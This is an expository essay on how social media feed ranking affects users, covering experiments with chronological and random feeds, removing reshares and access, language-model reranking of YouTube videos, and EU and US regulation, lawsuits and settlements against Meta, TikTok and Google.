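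Neither experiment could measure how creators would respond. Stray and colleagues expect it to strengthen the benefits, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructive posts. This could happen, but Goodhart's law applies here too. A publisher who knows a classifier scores compassion and personal stories highly can add a moving anecdote to a misleading post.

The benefit is also open to dispute. Scholars disagree about whether affective polarisation leads people to support political violence or undemocratic behaviour, and the Challenge found no change in support for violence. A platform might accept a small loss of revenue to prevent violence but not to make voters a point or two warmer towards one another.

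### Instructions to a language model

Ranking by hostility or compassion used to require a purpose-built classifier for each quality. A language model can instead follow written instructions, which makes new ranking goals easy to try, but the results depend on the wording. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on YouTube recommendations in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. They used the viewing histories of 97 American adults and asked three language models to reorder the 30 videos YouTube had suggested after each history.

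When the researchers told the models only to match videos to the viewer's history, the models chose more relevant videos than YouTube did but narrowed the range of political views. Two of the three models moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such videos before. The third, which declines most explicitly partisan requests, did not. When the researchers also told the models to broaden the range of views and demote extreme material, all three promoted much less of it and still chose more relevant videos than YouTube did.

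No viewer saw these rankings, so the test could not measure satisfaction or attitudes. The measure of extreme content is also rough. Human judges disagreed with the researchers' automatic labelling on 38% of the videos it flagged as conspiratorial or extreme, and they often disagreed with one another. A platform that demoted every flagged video would therefore hide a good deal of legitimate political argument.

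### Steering political feelings

Many people will object that a platform should not try to change how its users feel about political parties. Anger at a party can be justified, and a ranking that reduces it may protect politicians who deserve criticism. Such a ranking could also be abused. In the X experiment, the same tool made people colder towards their opponents as easily as it made them warmer, and an owner with political ambitions could use it on only one party's supporters.

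Defenders can reply that every ranking affects political feelings. In the Twitter audit, engagement ranking made readers think worse of their political opponents, although nobody intended this. Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that their ranking affected supporters of one party more than the other. They also removed nothing from the feed because of concerns about censorship, their colleague Chenyan Jia told Northeastern Global News. Stray and colleagues say they want to make political conflict constructive, not eliminate it.

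The reply shows that a platform cannot avoid influencing its users, but that does not entitle the platform to choose the direction. Demoting threats and insults, which many users would support whatever their politics, is different from ranking posts by their predicted effect on how people feel about a party. Both experiments ranked posts by their content and measured feelings afterwards. A platform that did the same could publish its criteria, let users turn the ranking off, and use surveys of political attitudes only to check for harm. It would have to tell users about the change, since most participants in the X experiment noticed no effect on their feeds.

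## Switching the ranking off

A platform can stop ranking, or remove a feature or service that depends on ranking, instead of looking for a better goal for the ranking. People call several acts "switching off", and evidence about one is a poor guide to the others.

| Act | What it removes | What it leaves in place | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the ranked feed | Predicted engagement and, usually, many of the quality terms in the formula | The accounts people follow, advertisements, private messages | The newest posts, or random or popular ones |
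| Removing a feature | One way for items to spread, or one prompt to keep watching | The ranking formula | Other items in the same slots, or a pause |
| Removing access | The whole service, including friends' news and private messages | Other services, and other people's use of this one | Other apps, television, time offline |

### What an unranked feed shows

Suppose the video service with four candidates fills its two slots at random. Over many screens, users will see the average of the pool.

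| Rule | Expected minutes | Mean probability of a bad experience |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by predicted minutes | 13 | 0.110 |
| No ranking | 11 | 0.0625 |
| Rank by minutes × probability of "worthwhile" | 9 | 0.015 |

Switching off the ranking lowers the risk by 43% and viewing time by two minutes. The redesigned formula doubles both reductions, to 86% and four minutes.

The result for the unranked feed depends entirely on what people post. If the channel behind the rumour uploads it five times instead of once, the mean probability rises to 0.081. If people instead post four more tutorials like the first, the mean falls to 0.036. Ranking by minutes would show the outrage clip and the rumour in all these cases. A chronological feed behaves much like the random one, except that it usually draws from the accounts each user follows.

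The comparison also depends on which ranking the platform switches off. If the service had already been subtracting 30 minutes for each expected bad experience, it would have been showing the comedy and the tutorial. Dropping the whole formula would then roughly quadruple the risk, from 0.015 to 0.0625. Real feeds have quality terms of this kind, so an experiment that replaces such a feed with a chronological one measures the effect of removing both those terms and the engagement ranking.

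*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* documents the averaging on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. For a month, 2 million users received random posts while 6 million kept their personalised feeds. The study classed political posts as toxic if they attacked or threatened India's Muslims. Among users who had previously seen the most toxic posts, those given random posts viewed about 19 in the month, 49% fewer than the 38 or so viewed by those with personalised feeds. Among users who had previously seen the fewest, those given random posts viewed about 13 instead of 10. Across all users, random posts reduced the average number of toxic posts viewed by 27%.

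Random posts therefore helped the people with the worst feeds and slightly harmed those with the best, because personalisation had been keeping toxic posts out of their feeds. Users shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but the March 2025 version of the paper reports that they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. A survey of over 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a shift of five percentage points.

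An unranked feed can also be worse than a ranked one that has no quality terms. In a simulation of Facebook, *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) found that moving from newest-first order to a "hot" ranking raised the average quality of what users saw from 0.409 to 0.481, but concentrated views on fewer messages. In the example of the four videos, ranking lowers quality because the worst videos hold attention longest. A platform has to measure which case applies to its own feed.

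### The 2020 election study

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of a chronological feed, run with Meta around the 2020 American election. A random group of consenting users saw the newest posts first for three months, while the rest kept the default ranking. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

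With a chronological feed, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, and political content increased on both platforms. But people on Facebook also saw fewer uncivil posts and slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. A single guardrail could therefore have made the chronological feed look worse or better than the ranked one, depending on whether the guardrail measured misinformation or incivility.

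None of these changes had a detectable effect on affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The study was large enough to detect changes in affective polarisation as small as about 0.032 SD. The five rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced it by 0.027 SD on average, so this study could easily have missed an effect of that size. That reduction is about as large as the average yearly increase in affective polarisation in the United States between 1978 and 2020. The result makes a large and rapid benefit from chronological order very unlikely, but it does not exclude a small one that builds up over years, or one that appears only when everybody's feed changes.

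The finding on untrustworthy content is more open to dispute. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed around the election that the original paper did not report. According to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*, these changes were meant to slow viral content and moderate inflammatory posts more strictly. The control group's feed may therefore have contained less untrustworthy content than usual.

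Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views on Facebook that went to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% between the election on 3 November and early March. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the gap between the two feeds.

As a rough estimate, suppose the changes cut the ranked feed's untrustworthy share by 24% from 3 November until the experiment ended on 23 December, which was 51 of its 91 days, and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the chronological feed's share would have been about 46% higher than the ranked feed's, instead of about 70% higher. Even if the changes had applied throughout the experiment, the corrected gap would still be about 29%. Correcting for the changes therefore makes the effect substantially smaller but does not reverse it. The correction is approximate,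 partly because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently.

If the emergency changes caused the 24% fall, they show that Facebook can reduce misinformation by adjusting its ranking. Chronological order increased misinformation's share. Meta later withdrew the measures, and Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some employees that it did so for the sake of growth. The public doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes were made or what effect they had, so outsiders cannot work out which ones were worth keeping.

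The dispute may matter little for attitudes. Untrustworthy sources supplied only about 3% of what the control group saw on Facebook, so a 70% increase would bring the figure to about 5%. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports another experiment from the same election, which cut such content in people's feeds by about 70% and found no measurable effect on many outcomes chosen in advance. It also found that exposure was highly concentrated, so these averages could hide an effect on the few people who see a great deal of such content.

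### Twitter's chronological group

Twitter kept a random group of users on a chronological feed from 2016. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, examined what the group saw in November 2021. After five years, its members still viewed about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed, so the gap was not just a temporary effect of adjusting to chronological order. In a much shorter Facebook test in 2018, time spent was down by 3% after 10 days and still falling when the test ended.

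As in the 2020 study, poor material made up a larger share of the chronological feed, with the rate of "marginally abusive" posts about 8% higher. But its users viewed so many fewer posts that they saw about a third fewer abusive ones in total. The same calculation gives a different result for Meta's platforms, if the number of posts people viewed fell in proportion to the time they spent.

| Chronological feed | Change in use | Change in the rate of poor material | Implied change in the total |
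|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, abusive posts | −38% | +8% | −33% |
| Facebook, untrustworthy sources | −20% | +70% | +36% |
| Instagram, untrustworthy sources | −10% | +20% | +8% |

Whether the rate or the total matters more depends on the harm. If each insult upsets its reader, Twitter's chronological users were better off. If the harm comes from a distorted impression of how other people behave, the proportion of abusive posts may matter more. A falling total on one platform overstates the benefit if people spend the saved time on another service where abuse is at least as common.

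Twitter also used people on its chronological feed to find out which politicians its ranking favoured. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) recounts that the study had about 2 million people on that feed. The ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but there was no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. The study measured what people saw, and a different experiment was needed to find out whether this changed what they thought.

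### Turning X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and 76% of the participants had been using the ranked one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 American users who completed the study, some had switched the ranking on, some had switched it off, and the rest had kept their original feed.

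News organisations supplied 11% of the posts in the ranked feed, compared with 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27%, compared with 22%. After adjustment for differences between users, the ranking made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. It also favoured posts that were already popular. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

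Among people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the ranking on raised an engagement index by 0.14 SD and moved an overall index of opinions on policies and current news by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Turning the ranking off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which was not quite significant, and did not detectably change opinions. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation, party loyalty or well-being.

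The averages for the four groups after seven weeks show the pattern.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities typical of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
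| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

On the first three questions, people who had just switched the ranking on ended up close to those who had used it all along, and people who had switched it off stayed close to those long-term users too. We would expect this if the ranking changes opinions fairly soon and the change lasts. The evidence is only suggestive, because people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others.

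The half of the experiment that switched the ranking off had more than three times as many participants as the other half, so a small sample alone doesn't explain the lack of an effect. The published estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 SD for the effect on opinions, which rules out a return of anything like 0.12 SD within seven weeks.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranking showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users then followed those activists. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the ranking off does not remove them. At the end of the study, the researchers checked the chronological feeds of a smaller group. The feeds of those who had switched the ranking on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds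 of those who had never switched.

New follows are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The proportion of people who followed any conservative account rose by only 3.7 percentage points, which seems too little to shift the group's average opinion by itself. Opinions may also persist because people don't reconsider the war in Ukraine whenever their feed changes. The researchers say that the follows help explain the asymmetry, and that unmeasured differences between people who had chosen different feeds may also contribute.

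The results come from one platform in one summer, and the effect seems to be concentrated among Republicans and independents. But they change the interpretation of the 2020 study, in which Meta switched the ranking off for people who had used it for years. Its null result could mean that the ranking had already had its effect. A platform that wants to undo the influence of its ranking would need to do more than offer a chronological tab. It could, for example, show users the accounts they followed after seeing them in a recommendation, and ask which ones to keep. The default feed matters more for new users, because the ranking has not yet shaped whom they follow.

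Switching the ranking off could also change a debate without changing anyone's opinions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed in which users could see only the opinion leaders they had already retweeted. Users engaged less on average but spread their attention more evenly over these leaders, and the debate became less segregated. An experiment that surveys individuals would not detect this effect, but so far the evidence for it comes from a model.

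### Removing a feature

Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation was unusually common among reshares. Removing reshares is more precise than giving up ranking, because it leaves the rest of the feed in place.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports another experiment by the 2020 study's team, in which a random group of Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. They saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less overall, and clicked less on partisan news. Their political attitudes did not detectably change, but their knowledge of the news was about 0.07 SD lower at the end.

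The loss of knowledge is small, but it is a reminder that a feature spreads good material as well as bad. Friends had been passing on accurate reports along with rumours, and nothing in the experiment restored the accurate ones. A platform could try to keep more of the benefit by limiting only long chains of reshares. Staff at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper said that quality and engagement conflicted especially strongly for posts with long chains.

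Like other tests on a sample of users, the experiment leaves out the effect on publishers. If Facebook removed the button for everyone, publishers would no longer have a reason to write things that people reshare in anger, and the benefit might be larger than the experiment measured. The loss might also be larger, since reshares help publishers with few followers find readers.

Autoplay, which automatically starts the next video, and infinite scroll, which loads more posts whenever the user nears the end, affect how long people continue, not what they see. Removing them might have much the same effect as making content less moreish in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. Requiring a tap before each video, for example, would give a user who has had enough another chance to stop. In the earlier example, lowering the moreishness from 5/6 to 1/2 shortens the session from ten items to six and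 raises the user's net benefit from 0 to 4.

That prediction comes from a model, and the size of the effect depends on how often people continue only because the next item has already started. A test would need to ask users whether they regretted the time they spent, because a successful change would look like a failure if measured only in minutes. The test should also run for months, because most of the benefit could disappear after a few weeks if people learn to tap without thinking.

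Turning a feature off for everyone by default has much more effect than offering a setting, as Instagram found with hidden like counts. The same is likely true of autoplay, since the people who most need help stopping are probably not the ones who look through settings.

### Removing access

In several experiments, researchers have paid people to deactivate their accounts. One in 2018 paid Facebook users to stay off the service for four weeks around the American midterm elections. Gauthier and colleagues report that this reduced political polarisation. They argue that the result fits their explanation, since people who leave the platform also stop seeing posts from accounts they had followed because of the ranking.

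The polarisation index fell by 0.16 SD, but much of this came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. People who have left Facebook will naturally see less of it. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer significant at the 5% level. The two measures of how warmly people felt towards the parties showed no significant change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that leaving Facebook changes what people see, but not that it makes them less hostile.

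A second deactivation experiment, during the 2020 election, found fewer self-reported votes for Trump, net of votes for his opponent, but Gauthier and colleagues note that the effect did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for significance. The effect was in the same direction as that of X's ranking, though on a different platform and with a much bigger intervention. If there is a political effect, neither experiment establishes which part of the service causes it.

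Individual deactivation is also a limited guide to policy because everyone else stays on the platform. A person who leaves alone misses invitations and news from friends, who keep posting as before. Removing access for a whole community could have different effects. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* cites studies in which attacks on immigrants fell when events outside users' control reduced social media use. An experiment based only on users' answers would have missed that benefit.

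Age limits remove access for a whole group. Since December 2025, Australia has required the main social media services to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Closing an account stops unwanted sexual advances in direct messages, which changing the feed's ranking would not do, but it also ends harmless conversations with friends.

The deactivation experiments are weak evidence about the effects of such a law. Most involved adults who agreed to leave, while an age limit applies to children who may want to stay and to many of their friends at the same time. Losing a service together might make children less lonely than losing it alone, because their friends also have to find other ways to meet. But it could be worse for a child whose only friends with similar interests live far away. Some children will use a false age, and others will watch public videos without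 an account. Both groups may still get recommendations, but without any protections the platform attaches to a teenager's account.

The number of accounts that companies close measures their compliance, not whether children are better off. An evaluation could compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds before and after the law took effect, and ask both groups about bullying, loneliness, sleep and the time they spend on other services. This comparison would probably understate any effect that spreads between the groups, since a service also changes for a 16-year-old when younger friends leave it. The evaluation would also need to distinguish children who had left from those who had only told their parents they had.

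### The cost of giving up personalisation

The chronological feeds reduced the time users spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. In the Indian experiment, showing random posts reduced time spent by 35%, but users viewed only 14% fewer posts, which suggests that they moved past each one more quickly. For each rupee of advertising revenue the company lost, an average user saw 2.5 fewer toxic posts. Users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment also cut their use the most, and they reported spending more time on other platforms, so harm there may have offset part of the improvement on this one.

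A shop has even more to lose from switching off personalised recommendations. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* describes an experiment on 555,800 customers of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which stopped using personal data in its recommendations for about half of them. Harvard Business Review (2024) reports that purchases fell by 81%. This is probably not a good estimate of what Alibaba would lose overall, because people who know what they want can search for it, but it suggests that recommendations are close to useless to shoppers when they are the same for everyone.

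These losses differ partly because the feeds kept different amounts of personalisation after the switch. A chronological feed still reflects a good deal of a user's interests through the accounts they follow, so someone who likes gardening continues to see posts from gardeners. Users of the Indian platform rarely followed one another, and the random feed had nothing to replace the lost predictions. The losses were also measured differently, and a person can scroll past a dull post in a second but will not buy a dull product. A platform can therefore expect to lose less from dropping engagement ranking if its users have first had time to choose what they follow.

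Users bear much of this loss. A purchase is a better sign of what someone wants than a minute of watching, and most of Alibaba's customers presumably did not regret what they bought. The case for switching the ranking off is strongest where engagement is a poor guide to what people value, as with political posts in the Twitter audit. This is a reason to remove engagement predictions only from the ranking of such content, as Facebook did with political posts.

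Removing personal data also gave mainstream products and larger sellers more exposure, according to Harvard Business Review, presumably because a system with no data about a customer does best by suggesting what most people buy. A small maker of left-handed scissors, for example, depends on the shop being able to identify left-handed customers. Where the law gives users a right to a feed without profiling, the largest sellers and publishers will gain if companies fill that feed with what is most popular.

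## Making platforms keep to the limits

A company that sets its own guardrails can also loosen them, and is most tempted to when they cost it money. Moehring and colleagues point out that raising short-term clicks and views suits a business funded by advertising, and that investors reward companies for large audiences. The harm falls mostly on users and on other people outside the company. If one platform cleans up its feed and its rivals don't, it may also lose users to them, as the experiment that hid toxic posts suggested.

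Whether an outside penalty makes a platform keep to a guardrail depends on how large the penalty is and how soon it comes. Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Suppose a guardrail would cost the company 1% of that, about $2 billion a year. The European Union can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which for Meta would be about $12 billion. If Meta expects a case to take four years and end in the maximum fine half the time, ignoring the guardrail saves it $8 billion against an expected fine of $6 billion. If the case takes two years, ignoring the guardrail saves only $4 billion, which is less than the expected fine.

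The result also depends on where the guardrail applies. If a quarter of the revenue comes from Europe, a guardrail for European users alone costs $0.5 billion a year, and complying is cheaper even if the case would take ten years. A European fine can therefore give a platform a good financial reason to protect European users but little reason to extend the guardrail to users elsewhere.

### The Digital Services Act

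The Digital Services Act is the European Union's main law on online platforms, and its strictest duties apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains two of these duties. Article 34 requires platforms to assess the risks their services create, including how the design of their recommenders influences those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. Article 38 also requires them to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone likes or does.

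Article 34 requires measurement. Article 35 leaves the remedy open, so a platform could respond by adding a guardrail, changing the objective or removing a feature. Article 38 requires platforms to let users switch profiling off, but it stays on for everyone who doesn't. Few users are likely to switch it off, just as few hid like counts when Meta let them. The option also has to suit the platform. Moehring and colleagues note that a service on which people do not follow accounts could not offer a feed of followed accounts.

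TikTok's 2025 risk report, which Isola analyses, shows how a platform can assess a risk without measuring it. TikTok accepts that repeated exposure to similar videos can harm well-being even when each video obeys its rules. But it groups this risk with others, such as extended use and social comparison, and rates the whole group "medium-high" before safeguards and "medium" after them. The main safeguard is a set of models that break up runs of similar videos on sensitive themes. These models act as a guardrail, but TikTok does not publish its margin, which is how much repetition they allow. It states only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

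The evidence for the lower rating is also weak. TikTok cites its removals of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but the models cover videos that break no rule. It measures how many people use its user controls, but not what happens to their feeds. Isola argues the right test is whether people get harmful runs of videos less often and for less time.

Even a published limit on runs could still allow a lot of harm. Suppose TikTok allowed no more than one video about sadness in any five. Someone who watches 300 short videos a day could still see 60 about sadness. A limit on the daily total would be more useful for the people most at risk.

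### Findings against TikTok and Meta

In 2026, the European Commission, which enforces these duties, made three preliminary findings about recommenders and related features. The table lists its criticisms of each company's measurement and the changes it suggested.

| Finding | Measurement | Objective | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 6 February | Disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as minors' use at night | Adapt the recommender | Disable infinite scroll over time; effective screen-time breaks |
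| Facebook and Instagram, 10 July | Disregarded information about minors' use at night | Make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; effective breaks |
| TikTok, 6 November | Did not adequately assess how the recommender draws users into "rabbit holes"; should test it regularly | Rely more on stated preferences; stop using viewing time | Make user controls easier to find and use |

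The European Commission's main complaint about TikTok's existing safeguards, in its February notice *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), is that people can easily dismiss the time-management tools. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means, according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

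The European Commission made the same complaint about Meta's tools in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), adding that they do not meaningfully reduce use even where Meta turns them on by default for teenagers. The Commission drew on Meta's internal data but gave no figures in the notice, so outsiders cannot judge how effective the tools are. Meta has rejected similar allegations in American courts. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), an article on the German constitutional-law site Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of the July finding contestable and argues that the finding's purpose is better understood as strategic and symbolic.

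The November finding, announced in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, deals most directly with the ranking itself. A senior EU official acknowledged that the target was TikTok's engagement-based business model, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains the Commission's view that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough, because TikTok gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they want.

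The effect of dropping viewing time from the objective would depend on what replaced it. If the video service ranked only by the probability that a user would rate a video "worthwhile", the user with an eating disorder from the earlier example would no longer see the outrage clip. They would see the tutorial (0.80), but also the clip about extreme dieting (0.75), which is the most dangerous video for them. Giving more weight to "not interested" would help people who are trying to get away from such videos. For those who still want them, the platform would also need to limit exposure. TikTok would also have to avoid shifting the weight from viewing time to clicks. YouTube stopped ranking by clicks because this rewarded misleading thumbnails.

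All three findings are provisional. The companies can inspect the Commission's files and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. Press coverage up to mid-November 2026 mentioned no final decision or fine in any of the three cases. The investigation of Meta began in May 2024, so even the preliminary finding took almost 26 months.

*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) calls for the EU to set binding design rules. Such rules would probably be quicker to enforce, because a regulator can check whether autoplay is off much faster than it can show that a company's safeguards are ineffective. But a rule about autoplay wouldn't cover the next feature that keeps people watching. According to Isola, the planned Digital Fairness Act may require companies to give consumers effective controls for turning such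 features off.

### Trials and settlements in the United States

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*, published after the August settlement, puts Meta's share at $4.2 million and that of Google, YouTube's owner, at $1.8 million, and reports that Meta was appealing. The award is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar cases are pending. If Meta lost 3,000 of them on the same terms, it would owe $12.6 billion.

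An award of damages does not require a company to make any particular change, so one that fears more verdicts can choose whether to change its ranking, remove a feature, add warnings or settle. Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles case around the start of jury selection in late October. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reported that the trial would probably continue against only Snap, the owner of Snapchat.

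In a larger trial, which opened in Oakland on 18 August and lasted less than ten days, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing its apps to addict children and hiding the risks. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). At the time, the multistate agreement still needed the judge's approval.

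Most of the agreed changes concern how long and when teenagers use the apps. Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* lists these among others for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which parents can extend and which does not count direct messages;
- no access to feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. by default;
- a pause after every 15 minutes of continuous use;
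- hidden like counts by default;
- the option of a chronological feed, which parents can make the default.

The settlement disables some features and limits time spent, but allows Meta to keep its personalised ranking and choose what that ranking rewards. An independent auditor will assess how well the changes work.

About $12.7 billion of the money is guaranteed, spread over ten years, or roughly 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The effect on one quarter's accounts was much larger. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports about $10 billion in legal expenses connected with the August agreement, in a quarter when operating income fell 37% to $13 billion. The $25 billion penalty in the headline comes from a separate New Mexico case about misleading statements. In a child-safety case, a court in the same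 state ordered Meta to pay $942 million and make its platforms safer, and Meta is challenging that order too.

The remaining $5.3 billion is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and make matching payments. This condition addresses the problem that a platform acting alone loses users, but by early November neither rival had joined. TikTok has separately agreed with Alabama to pay at least $100 million and limit teenagers' time on the platform.

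Lawsuits may also discourage platforms from measuring harm. The states relied on Meta's internal research, which they said linked Instagram to depression, anxiety and poor body image. A lawyer at another platform might conclude that it is safer not to do such research. A legal duty to measure harm would remove that option.

### State laws on feeds for minors

American states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, by Moehring and colleagues' count. More than a dozen became law, and companies or their allies challenged many of those in court. New York passed a law in 2024 that required a parent's consent for minors to have personalised feeds. California's Assembly Bill 1709, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, is stricter. From 1 January 2027, it bans platforms from offering autoplay or an "addictive feed" to anyone under 16.

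The law defines such a feed as one that uses information about a user or their device to recommend, select or prioritise material that users have posted, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*. Under-16s may keep accounts without these features, and platforms must verify ages. Mint's *Meta, Google and TikTok sue California over new law* puts the maximum penalty at $50,000 for each affected minor, so a company that ignored the law for 100,000 children could face up to $5 billion in penalties.

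California has chosen to switch off personalised ranking, whatever it optimises for. Read literally, the law's definition covers a feed that maximises watch time, but also one that ranks by children's survey answers or moves dieting videos down for a child who seems vulnerable. The law could therefore help some children and harm others, as random posts did for users of the Indian platform. Moehring and colleagues object that blanket restrictions also rule out personalised feeds that would be good for users.

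Google, Meta and TikTok each sued on 4 November, and no court had ruled by 6 November. They argue that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. In its complaint, quoted in *Google, Meta, TikTok sue to block California youth social media law* (2026), Meta accuses the state of overriding its "editorial judgments". TikTok compares its feed to the selections that bookstores and television networks make, according to Boston 25 News' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*. Google says recommendations help children find suitable videos.

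The bookstore comparison fits some feeds better than others. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression, but left open whether the same applies to a feed that responds solely to how users behave. A platform that demotes tabloid videos because it thinks they are bad is exercising judgement much as an editor does, but that judgement is harder to see in a formula that shows whatever a person will watch longest. If courts follow this distinction, platforms that already use quality scores will have a stronger free-speech defence than those that rank by engagement alone.

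Some critics with no stake in engagement also oppose the California law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls it "a massive privacy and free speech nightmare". To find the users under 16, a platform has to check the ages of adults as well, which threatens anonymity. The group also argues that teenagers use social media for political activism and could lose access to important information.

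The Meta settlement also raises free-speech concerns. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers think its terms would not survive constitutional scrutiny if a law or court order imposed them. The states avoided that test because Meta agreed to the terms, but a settlement binds only the company that signs it.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

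Rules that require disclosure interfere less with what a platform shows, although companies have challenged some of those as compelled speech. Moehring and colleagues, a group of experts whom the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University brought together, designed their main proposals to fit American law. They want platforms to publish:

- the data that go into a recommender and the weights in its formula;
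- the metrics by which the company measures long-term value to users;
- the metrics by which it judges the teams responsible for ranking;
- the audited results of their long holdback experiments.

Publishing the weights is probably not the most useful of these ideas, because their effect on a feed also depends on the predictions. Outsiders could learn more from the metrics set for teams, because employees build what their company rewards. It took a leak to show that a fall in sessions could stop a Facebook team from demoting posts that were "bad for the world". A disclosure requirement covering such limits would have made this public without a leak.

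The group would also require platforms to offer a choice of recommenders, including at least one that supports long-term value. Minors would get such a recommender by default, or a non-personalised feed if the platform knows too little about what is good for them. Outside the United States, the group would extend the long-term default to everyone. It would also have platforms publish samples of their most widely spread posts and of what people see in a typical session.

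This kind of default requires a new objective, but "long-term value" is so vague that a company could define it as retention, which can stay high even if the feed is bad for users. A regulator could reduce this problem by also requiring survey evidence, such as whether people regret the time they spend on the platform. The holdback results would then show whether a year of changes had made the survey answers worse. Publishing the results would not be enough, because someone would still have to set the margin and act when a platform exceeded it.

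### Proof of harm

A design can harm people without giving them a recognised psychiatric disorder. Meta's argument in the states' case, that social media addiction is not a formally recognised psychiatric condition, is therefore a fair reply only to claims of a diagnosis. A better reason for caution is that experiments on ranking have mostly found small effects on well-being or none. Hiding toxic posts even worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression, so a regulator that ordered every platform to do it might harm the people it wanted to protect.

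A small average effect can conceal serious harm to a minority. If a feature lowered the well-being of 1% of teenagers by one standard deviation, the average would fall by only 0.01 SD, but on a platform with 10 million teenage users, 100,000 would be much worse off. A jury's verdict on whether a product harmed one young woman is poor evidence about its effect on the other 99% of teenagers.

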